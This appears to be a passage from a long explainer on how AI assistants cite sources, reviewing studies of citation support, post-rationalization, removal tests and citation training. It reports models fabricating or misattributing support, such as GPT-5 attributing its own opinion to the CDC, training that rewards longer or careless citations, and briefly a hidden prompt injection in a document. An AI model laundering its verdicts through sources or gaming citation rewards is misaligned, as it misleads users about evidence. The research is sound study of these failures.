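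*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, covers more typical questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The sourcing category is broader than precision because it includes answers that gave no source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

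One of Gemini's answers shows that a claim can name a source and still be poorly supported. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France programme for the claim that he had. Its link led to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information, and Gemini also altered a quotation. It attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in Le Monde. To have any chance of learning who first made the claim, a user would have had to find the page, follow its footnote and get past a paywall.

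The assistants were improving, at least for the BBC. The share of answers with a significant problem was 37%, down from 51% in a similar test BBC journalists had run a few months earlier. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether newer models have kept improving.

### The CiteTrace study

A much larger test followed in May 2026. Seo and colleagues built a dataset called CiteTrace to measure whether cited sources support the answers and suit the questions. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, covering subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and politics. They put all 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, then downloaded the cited pages. After removing citations they couldn't evaluate, they had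 761,495 pairs of answer text and source.

An AI judge compared each pair and chose one of five ratings:

- Supported (61.2% of citations): the claim is in the source.
- Amplified (7.1%): the source makes the claim with less certainty or in a narrower form.
- Contradicted (1.1%): the source concludes the opposite.
- Misattributed (6.1%): the source has related content but doesn't make the claim in that context.
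- Fabricated (24.5%): the claim isn't in the source at all.

Seo and colleagues report that 30.6% of citations distort their source, counting only those that are fabricated or misattributed. They excluded the other two groups because the source contains the claim in some form, which a reader could check. That reasoning is odd when the source concludes the opposite. The failure rate is 38.8% if we count every citation without full support.

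This study and the 2023 audit used different questions, units of text and rules for partial support, so comparing them does not show that citations have got worse.

### How CiteTrace judged whether a source was suitable

To judge whether a source suited the question, Seo and colleagues made two grids of scores from 1 to 5, counting 1 and 2 as failures. One grid scores six types of publisher on each of ten subjects. On medicine, for example, official bodies and research papers score 5, news outlets 3, companies 2, and blogs and forums 1. On programming, forums score 5 because programmers test one another's solutions there. The earlier figure of 27.1% for citations from an unsuitable type of source comes from this grid. The rate was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other subjects.

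The other grid compares what the user wants with the purpose of the cited page. For example, a promotional page scores 1 if the user wants a fact, and an opinion piece scores 5 if the user wants opinions. Only 5.1% of citations failed on this grid. Panels of specialists independently scored citations on both grids, and their consensus was always less than two points from the researchers' score.

The grids are reasonable for everyday questions, but they rate types of publisher, not individual pages. An official page on medicine always gets the top score of 5, so the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism would too. An assistant that repeated that page accurately would also pass the check on whether the source supports the claim. Politics isn't one of the ten subjects, although one of the 28 communities is about it. The grids are therefore least informative where respectable institutions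 disagree or a government has taken a side.

Models that represented their sources more accurately tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 took only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% of its citations distorted the source. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 30.1% from unsuitable types of source, but only 12.3% distorted the source. For example, when asked why people shouldn't exercise after giving blood, Claude accurately reported advice from an unsuitable source, a fitness app's blog.

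GPT-5 did the opposite when a user asked about the claim that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. It cited the CDC for a sentence saying that about 99.4% did not die, but that death alone is "a trivially narrow standard". The judge rated this as fabricated, because neither the figure nor the comment appears on the CDC's page. But the page does estimate 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

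1 − 921,000/146,600,000 ≈ 0.994.

Under the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, the figure should pass for the same reason that Harrison's age does. The comment should fail because it is GPT-5's own opinion attributed to the CDC. A single rating for the whole sentence doesn't distinguish the harmless calculation from the minor misattribution.

### How reliable the CiteTrace figures are

The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Seo and colleagues compared its ratings of support with those of three people on 200 examples, and it matched the majority 90.5% of the time, which is good agreement for this kind of task. But they warn that another judge might produce different absolute figures, and they put more weight on comparisons between models.

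Some of those comparisons are shaky too, because the researchers extracted the answer text differently for different companies. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation, which may include a claim the citation wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text". In the example about giving blood, this text matches the blog's almost word for word. If the field contains the passage quoted from the source and not the model's own sentence, the judge was partly comparing sources with themselves, and Claude's low failure rate is weaker evidence that its citations support its claims.

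The researchers also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, or roughly 8,000 words. A claim drawn from the end of a long official report could therefore look fabricated. This would mostly lower the scores of models such as GPT-5, which took 41.8% of its citations from official sources. The trade-off between support and suitability may be real, but these choices could have exaggerated it.

A comparison between two Perplexity models avoids most of these problems, because the researchers extracted both models' text in the same way. The model that reasons before it answers distorted its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary one. The two were about equally likely to cite unsuitable sources. A model can apparently report its sources more accurately without choosing better ones.

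The researchers couldn't download the pages for 36.8% of the citations. Many forums and blogs block automated visitors, and the researchers' software couldn't read PDF files. They argue that their failure rates are lower bounds, since forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources. But they also note that many of the missing PDFs were research papers and official documents, and leaving those out makes the sources look less suitable than they were. They also couldn't check how accurately the models reported any of the missing pages. This is a serious gap for contested questions, where the best evidence is often a study or a long report in PDF form.

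Some pages had disappeared. GPT-5 linked a sentence about warming in New England to the Fifth National Climate Assessment, but the government website that hosted it had been shut down months earlier. Naming the assessment in the sentence would have let a reader search for another copy, which is one advantage of attribution over a bare link.

None of the ten models is among the newest of late 2026, and Seo and colleagues caution that the rankings could change within a few months. The effect of having many citations per answer is likely to last longer. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations distorted their source, but it gave so many that 62.9% of its answers contained at least one that did. Users also can't tell from an answer whether its citations support it. For example, all ten models correctly told a user that ordinary fish-oil supplements contain negligible vitamin A. Every citation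 from the two Claude models supported what they wrote, but 80% or more of those from the Google and Perplexity models did not.

### How a dropped qualifier makes an attribution false

The amplified citations, which the headline figure leaves out, may matter most for contested claims. Disputes among experts are often about how far a finding extends, so an assistant can misreport one by leaving out a few words. The study by Cox and East is an example:

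- "Cox and East found that where immigration arrests jumped, employment fell by 1.3% among US-born men with no more than a high-school education."
- "Cox and East found that where immigration arrests jumped, employment fell by 1.3% among US-born men."
- "Cox and East found that immigration arrests cut the employment of US-born workers by 1.3%."

Only the longest version is accurate. The shortest applies a result about less-educated men in certain places to every US-born worker. Suppose that these men hold a fifth of the jobs held by US-born workers, and that nobody else lost work. Even in the places where arrests jumped, total employment of US-born workers would then fall by only about 0.26% (0.2 × 1.3%). An assistant that gave the shortest version would overstate the effect fivefold, even though it cited real economists and a real figure.

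Leaving out a source's stated level of confidence also misrepresents the source. The CIA said it had only low confidence in its judgement about the coronavirus's origin, so "The CIA concluded that the virus came from a laboratory" overstates how sure the agency was.

These errors are easy to miss. A user who checked the claim about employment would find the 1.3% in the source and might stop checking. Seo and colleagues checked their published examples by searching the source for important words. This method catches invented details but would often miss an omission.

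A user who gets only the title of a 500-page report has little chance of finding a qualifier that the assistant left out, so it would help if assistants quoted the passage they relied on. But this is harder for models than finding the right document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on both tasks, scoring them out of 100 on a measure that combines recall and precision. On biomedical questions, one model scored 58 for choosing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passages. The other scored 37 and 29. When software replaced each inexact quotation with the closest matching text in the document, the first model's quoting score rose from 6 to 24. Larger models would probably do better.

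### Why contested claims are harder to score

There is some evidence that assistants support their claims less well on open-ended questions. In the 2023 audit, recall averaged 63.4% on queries with a short factual answer, but 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Precision was also lower on the essay questions, at 67.8% compared with 77.4%. Liu and colleagues suspected that engines make unsupported statements when no web page answers the question directly.

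The journalists in the EBU and BBC study also found more problems when a question called for careful attribution. They found significant faults, not counting sourcing problems, in 40% of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate was even higher, at 47%, for answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, probably because the figure kept changing. In CiteTrace, the broad category of the question made almost no difference to how often models distorted their sources. But those categories, such as science and technology, mix settled and contested questions, so this doesn't show that contested claims are just as easy to support.

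Even careful raters can disagree about whether a source supports a contested claim. The number of World Cup hosts is easier to check, because raters only have to look for a number in the source. Suppose instead that an assistant writes that "critics call Orbán a dictator" and cites an article in which a critic calls him authoritarian. One rater might accept this as a paraphrase, while another might object that the words mean different things. The dispute over Orbán is largely about which of those words fits him, so the raters would have to take a position on the question the answer was supposed to leave open.

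Raters may also differ on whether citations support a claim that experts disagree. An assistant might write "Economists disagree about immigration's effect on jobs" and cite Borjas and colleagues alongside Caiumi and Peri. A lenient rater would accept the two papers together as support because their results conflict. A strict rater would object that neither citation is for a statement about what economists in general think.

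An assistant's own verdict is the hardest sentence to score. The longest of the five sample answers about immigration ended by saying that, on balance, the evidence favours a small effect. That judgement weighs several sources, and it need not appear in any one of them. The 2023 audit requires a citation for every sentence about the world, so an honest verdict without one lowers recall. The assistant could raise its score by leaving out the verdict, but the user would lose the most useful sentence. It could also attach the verdict to the nearest respectable source, as GPT-5 did with its comment about Covid-19 deaths. A developer who pursued high recall on contested questions could inadvertently encourage laundering.

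A better scoring method would treat the verdict separately from the attributed claims. Raters would check those claims, including their qualifiers, against the sources. They would then ask whether the assistant presented the verdict as its own and whether the cited evidence makes it reasonable. Judging whether the verdict is reasonable requires someone who knows the field and looks beyond the cited sources. An answer that accurately reported three studies finding job losses and ignored seven that found none would score 100% on both recall and precision.

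## Whether the model used the source it cites

A model that has retrieved documents can still answer from its training, as the test about the capital of France showed. If one of the documents happens to agree with the answer, the model can cite it. The citation then supports the answer but wrongly implies that the model got it from the document, and the user can't tell from the text.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines faithful citation for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers with retrieved documents. It calls a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Tests of support, such as CiteTrace, don't check for this causal effect. Post-rationalization is writing the answer first and then attaching a source that seems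 to fit.

### Why the order matters for contested claims

No one is harmed if a model remembers that Paris is the capital of France and finds a source afterwards, but doing the same with the immigration question can mislead users. Suppose a model tends to answer that immigration creates jobs because of its training text. The system retrieves the papers by Borjas and colleagues and by Azoulay and colleagues, but the model writes what it would have written anyway and cites Azoulay and colleagues. A user would reasonably assume that the assistant had weighed the research, when the research didn't affect its conclusion.

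How much the user should learn from the verdict depends on a ratio:

P(verdict "creates jobs" if the retrieved research favours it) / P(same verdict if the research favours the opposite).

For a model that follows what it retrieves, these probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9, so the verdict is good evidence of what the retrieved research shows. If the model answers from training instead, both might be 0.9. The ratio is then 1, and the verdict is no evidence of what the research shows. The user can't tell which kind of model wrote the answer by checking that the cited source supports it, because either kind could have found a supporting source.

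There is some evidence that models generate an answer before they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested AI search agents, which run many searches in a row, on hard factual questions. For every model, more than half of the search queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the models used it within their next three steps less than a third of the time.

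The researchers also removed all the supporting documents from the search index. With no search tool at all, six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. With the stripped index, they answered only 6.2%. So when the models could find no support for a right answer they remembered, they often didn't give it. The need for confirmation can therefore restrain a model that starts with a guess on a factual question. It would restrain the model much less on a contested question, where a search usually turns up some support for either side.

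### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a way to test for post-rationalization without looking inside the model:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved documents, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a document that the model did not cite for those words.
3. They ask the question again, with the altered document among the others.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same words.

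The copied words were usually a fragment such as "Emperor penguin", which proves nothing by itself, so a model that chose its citations by meaning should not switch.

They ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained specifically to ground its answers in documents. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These figures count only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original words reappeared in the second answer.

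Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked, for example, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. The researchers then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model still named Ledger but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

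A model might have cited some of the altered passages even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model saw the same passages without the planting, and subtracted:

effect of planting = citation rate with planting − citation rate without planting.

In their main version, the researchers planted four words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The control rate is zero by design, because deleting the words restores the original prompt and they had set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. On one dataset, the model followed the planted words for 52 of 371 sentences, so the effect was 52/371 − 0/371, or 14.0%.

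The control matters more in another version, where the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. If they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time after planting. The rate without planting was 100%, because they had picked those passages for having been cited, so the high rate after planting doesn't show post-rationalization.

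Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the effect of planting in the main version.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
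| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was measurably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. This isn't surprising, since those rewards didn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer was correct.

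The study could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more. A fall that large would have halved the base model's rate on Natural Questions, and the rate on RAGTruth was too low to fall that far. The results therefore rule out a large improvement but not a modest one.

The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but in this test every model got the same five passages and could not look for more. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and most of the questions had short factual answers. These limitations, along with the low rates on RAGTruth that the researchers couldn't explain, are reasons not to treat "one citation in seven" as a general figure.

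### Whether the answer came from memory

Khan and Bhuyan point out that a moved citation may have a more innocent explanation, which is that the model followed its instructions too literally. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon summary did contain the words of the answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

Even without that complication, the planting test shows how a model chooses its citations, not where it got its answer. The model may have read the article about Ledger both times but failed to cite it reliably. To find out whether an answer came from memory, researchers have to change the facts in the passages.

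In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates and other numbers in retrieved passages to test whether a model used the passages it cited. For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, they changed 1977 to 1952 throughout. The model still wrote 1977, which must have come from training, and cited three of the passages, none of which contained that year. On another question, the same model followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

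Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Among the five Qwen models, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest, at 13.3%. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not indicate where a claim came from.

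These rates partly measure good judgement, because an absurd date warrants suspicion. When the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the largest Qwen model's rate fell to 8.5%. In about a quarter of its answers in the main test, that model reported the altered date and warned that it looked wrong. Similarly, an assistant could usefully report a surprising study's finding and add that it conflicts with other research.

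The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model usually deferred to the passages. It could produce the true value for 220 claims without any passages, and it followed the altered passages on 191 of those claims. But a passage can override a model's memory of a date more easily than its general lean on immigration, which no single document contradicts outright.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. This was partly because the checkers were weak, since the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory and a careful reader would have noticed. In ordinary use, the passages are unaltered and usually agree with the model's memory, so even a perfect support checker would usually miss claims made from memory.

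### Inside the citation decision

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for what causes it to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, from one run into the other. If copying the activations at a certain point changed how likely the model was to add a citation, that point was involved in citing.

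Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. Early in its processing, the model linked "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet changing only the activations at "Uganda" in the question could make a citation appear or disappear. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that one process determines whether the model cites, while another runs alongside it and produces the answer.

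The researchers also found that strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. This supports the idea that answering and citing are separate processes, but the researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two may overlap more than it seems. They also studied only one fairly small model and mostly gave it one document at a time, so their results reveal more about whether a model cites than about which source it picks.

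If larger models use similar cues, matching names would be a poor guide on contested questions. For example, every paper the search returns on immigration and employment will mention both, whether or not it affected the assistant's verdict.

### Removal tests

Another way to find out whether a model used a passage is to delete it and see whether the answer changes. The simplest version removes one passage at a time, but this can fail when two passages contain the same fact, because the model can take the fact from the passage that remains.

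Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random combinations instead. They divide the retrieved text into sentences, remove a random selection, and calculate the probability *p* that the model would still produce a given statement. After 32 or more rounds, they fit the equation

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and so on for the others. The weight *w*₁ is the first sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. A weight of 2 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds that the model produces the statement by e², or about 7.4. Most weights are zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

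If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a check of support can show that no source backs the claim, but ContextCite can identify the sentence the model misread. When an attacker had hidden instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite seems less able to tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the source. When Abbas and colleagues tried it on one of their models, it did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had designed it for a slightly different purpose, to measure how much each source contributes. A model that learned a fact in training may still produce it after the passage is deleted, even if it used the passage the first time. So if deleting the passage changes little, that doesn't prove the model ignored it.

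A large change can be hard to interpret too. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer whose citations passed its audit, even though removing one cited source had little effect on the output and removing any of seven uncited ones changed it. But the score counts changes in wording as well as substance, and about half of the documents will always exceed the threshold for "influential". This one example is therefore weak evidence that the citations were misleading.

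Developers can also check whether an agent's answer came before its evidence. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) automatically flags searches in which an agent proposes the right answer before retrieving any evidence for it. Human annotators confirmed this in 89% of the flagged searches they inspected and found it in only 3% of the unflagged ones. A similar check could show whether an agent wrote down its verdict on immigration before opening any papers, but it would miss a leaning the agent hadn't written down.

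None of these studies tested a contested question. A researcher could test one by editing every retrieved study on immigration to report large job losses. If the assistant still concluded that immigration had only a small effect on jobs, that conclusion would not have come from those studies.

### Whether support is enough

Someone could object that users don't need to know any of this. If the National Academies report supports a sentence, the user can verify it there, and how the model arrived at the sentence is a matter for engineers. Scholars also find some of their references after the fact. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers. The researchers said 54% of the references had a minor or very minor influence on their choices. They had found about 58% before the project or early in it,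 and the rest later, while analysing results, writing up or responding to reviewers.

The comparison with scholars is not exact. Scholars can have good reasons to cite a work that had little influence on their project, such as to give background or to criticise it. A scientific paper also normally sets out its own data or arguments, so readers don't have to infer the basis for its conclusion from the references. In an assistant's answer, the cited sources are often the only basis the user can see.

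The objection holds for claims that the assistant attributes properly. If a sentence reports what Borjas and colleagues found, it doesn't matter whether the model just read their paper or remembered it from training, because a user can fully verify the sentence by checking the paper.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the assistant's verdict and its choice of sources. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes rationalization as favouring a conclusion for a reason that has little to do with whether it is justified, then letting that preference bias the search for justifications and their assessment. A model that searches this way can mislead the user with accurate citations, like the three hand-picked studies of job losses.

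When an assistant cites a source it found after reaching its verdict, it also hides which evidence the verdict depends on. Suppose a user discovers a serious flaw in the paper by Azoulay and colleagues. The user should now doubt the verdict if the assistant based it on that paper, but the flaw makes little difference if the verdict came from thousands of news stories and forum posts in the training data. People who disagree about immigration need to know what evidence their disagreement depends on, and this kind of citation leads them to examine the wrong evidence.

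A verdict from training can be as good as one based on five retrieved passages, because it may reflect hundreds of papers. Discounting one outlying result because of them is sound reasoning. The only dishonesty would be in presenting that verdict as the product of the cited papers. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. But the model would have to detect when it is answering from memory, and researchers with far more access to its workings can't yet do that reliably. An assistant can avoid the problem by presenting the verdict as its own judgement and citing each study only for what that study found.

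## How attribution is trained into a model

An assistant would avoid much of this trouble if it kept its own conclusions separate from its sources' findings, but it won't do that reliably unless its training rewards it. Researchers have been training models to cite sources for about five years. Their methods teach a model to support factual claims, and a developer who wanted a model to handle disputes well would probably start with them.

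### Imitation and human preference

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The models could search, follow links and quote passages, and each quoted passage became a reference for the final answer. They first learned by imitating about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

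A model trained only by imitation is unlikely to do much better than the people it copies, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. In the full procedure, a rater read both answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. Raters judged only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim and did not have to research the facts themselves, which would have been difficult and subjective. A comparison took about ten minutes, and raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

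Very little of this detail reached the model, because the researchers trained only on the rater's final choice of the better answer. From those choices, a second model, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A rater's doubts about a reference could lower an answer's score only if they changed which answer the rater chose. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

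Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if the references don't reflect the evidence fairly. A rater who sees only the extracts the model collected can't easily notice a study it left out. The researchers saw early signs of the problem, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. If asked why immigrants take jobs from citizens, it might well have found references for an answer that assumed they do. Five contract raters supplied about half of the data, so their ideas of a trustworthy source had a large influence.

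*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system that made the evidence easier to check by following each answer with a page title and an exact quotation from the page. Once the model began to quote, software could keep the quotation exact by allowing only words that continued a passage in the retrieved document. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. They then chose between two answers, and a reward model learned from their judgements.

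GopherCite's best answers were plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions from the Reddit forum. It could reply "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the success rates on those rose to about 90% and 80%.

Those higher rates exclude the questions GopherCite declined. Out of 100 factual questions, it would answer 80 well if it attempted them all, but only 63 (90% of 70) if it declined 30. Declining those 30 would avoid about 13 bad answers and lose about 17 good ones. For 100 Reddit questions, declining 30 would be a better trade, avoiding about 19 bad answers and losing about 11 good ones.

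Declining to answer a contested question is a poor substitute for describing the dispute. WebGPT similarly had a command for skipping a question as nonsense or controversial. Its raters could also flag questions that shouldn't be answered, until the researchers removed that option because they felt raters were overusing it.

A quotation can also support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% of the same answers truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format encourages such answers because GopherCite had to quote something, and it is hard to find a page stating that an energy drink does not make people grow wings.

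The reward model received only the quotation, not the page around it, so a quotation that stopped just before an important qualification could score as well as a fair one. Menick and colleagues listed cherry-picked quotations among the problems they had not solved. They also listed contentious claims, where a model may present one view as true when society has reached no consensus, or present a majority opinion as fact.

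### Rewarding citations separately

Human comparisons are slow, and they mix the quality of the citations with everything else a rater likes about an answer. A developer can instead score the citations separately and add that score to the reward:

R = A + w × C

Here *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *C* is the share of citations that support their sentences, and *w* is the weight the developer gives to citations.

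Suppose training could lead a model into either of two habits. A careless model answers as well as it can and attaches whichever source looks close. It gets 80% of its answers right, but only 30% of its citations support their sentences. A careful model leaves out anything it can't find a source for, including some right answers that it remembers. It gets 74% of its answers right, and 90% of its citations support their sentences. The average rewards are:

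| Weight on citations | Careless model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.785 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

Careful citing gets a higher reward than careless citing only if the weight on citation quality is above 0.1, which is the loss in correctness divided by the gain in citation quality (0.06/0.60). Below that, training favours careless citing even though the reward includes a term for good citations. At a weight of zero, citations don't affect the reward, which probably explains why Khan and Bhuyan found no measurable gain in faithfulness among search agents trained for correct answers.

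A very high weight causes a different problem. If *w* is 2, a wrong answer with perfect citations earns 2 points, as much as a right answer with only half of its citations correct. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a way to avoid this when training search agents, which is to add a citation-based reward only when the agent's final answer is correct. The extra reward also depends on how complete and well connected the agent's evidence is, because an agent rewarded only for right answers may still take shortcuts or make things up on the way to them.

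That solution needs an answer key, and a contested question doesn't have one. If the developer writes "immigration has little effect on jobs" in the key, training will teach the model to assert it. If the developer leaves the key blank, no answer can count as correct, so the model never gets the extra reward.

The citation score also depends on how strict the judge is, and the judge is often another model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, has the judge first decide whether a sentence needs a citation. Sentences with numbers, comparisons or attributions need one, but a summary of claims the answer has already cited does not. This exemption is useful for contested questions because an assistant could end with its own verdict without having to attribute it to a source.

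The instructions for judging the cited text are more lenient, and count a snippet as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. The judge would probably accept a citation of Cox and East for the overstated claim that immigration arrests cut the employment of US-born workers by 1.3%. If a developer used this judge's verdicts as a reward, a model would lose little by dropping qualifiers.

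A stricter judge of whether sources support claims would also not show whether the model had used those sources. Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, turning their planting test into a training penalty that would apply whenever a citation followed the planted words. A model could avoid the penalty by always citing the first passage, so developers would also have to check that the cited passage supports the claim.

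### Testing citations by deleting text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, obtained a training signal without human raters or an answer key. Their method keeps the model's sentence fixed and changes the documents it can draw on. If the sentence depends on the cited text, deleting that text should make the model much less likely to write the same sentence. If the cited text is sufficient, the model should still be likely to write the sentence when that text is all it has. The reward combines the two tests:

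log p(sentence, given only the cited text) − log p(sentence, given everything except the cited text)

Suppose the model writes a sentence with probability 0.4 when it has only the cited text and 0.05 when it has everything except the cited text. The reward is log(0.4/0.05), or about 2.1. For an irrelevant citation, the two probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a reward of about −2.2. The probability of a whole sentence is usually much smaller, but the reward depends only on the ratio.

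The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model propose ten sets of citations for each sentence and kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these sets to its original citations. Its score on a test that combines citation recall and precision rose from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten sets. The accuracy of its answers hardly changed.

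The improvement depended on controlling for citation length. The sets with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on them learned to cite more text rather than choose it better. On one group of questions, its average citation grew from about 84 to 153 tokens (words or fragments of words), and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the original citations when those were shorter, so that length no longer indicated which set was better. With that change, precision rose to 82.3%. But when they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, the citations became very long again and most of the gain disappeared.

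SelfCite's reward comes closer to measuring faithfulness than checking whether a source supports a claim does, because it depends on which text affected the model's output. But it scores the citations without judging the sentences they're attached to, so a model that wrote about only the studies on one side could still get an excellent score. Like ContextCite, it can also undervalue a source for a claim the model already knew from training.

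### Teaching a model where it learned something

All of these methods require the model to have documents to cite when it answers. For claims a model draws from its training, developers would have to teach it the source along with the fact. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* tested this with 100,000 short documents about fictional people. The researchers gave each document a label and continued training a small model on the labelled text. They then used half the documents to teach the model to answer questions and give the label of the source, and tested it on the other half.

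When the label appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could answer questions but was poor at naming the source. The researchers suspect it had learned to connect the label with the whole document and not with each fact. When the label followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47% of the questions it answered correctly, but the repeated labels made it worse at predicting ordinary text.

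Huang and colleagues used real documents as well as invented ones. Their synthetic questions and answers helped most on questions about scientific papers, but even there about two-thirds of the citations did not match the expected paper. They also found that a model can memorize titles without being able to use them. A version simply trained on the documents more times gave the right title 75% of the time when shown a document's full text, but only 6% of the time when it had to cite a source for its own answer. The version trained on synthetic questions and answers scored 95% and 54%.

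Both projects prevented invented references by restricting the model to a list of real titles or labels. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which had no such restriction. It scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on the scientific questions and zero for citation precision. A model restricted to real titles can still name the wrong paper, which may be harder to catch than an invented one. A user who searches for a nonexistent paper will find nothing and become suspicious. If the paper exists and is about the right subject, the user may not read far enough to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

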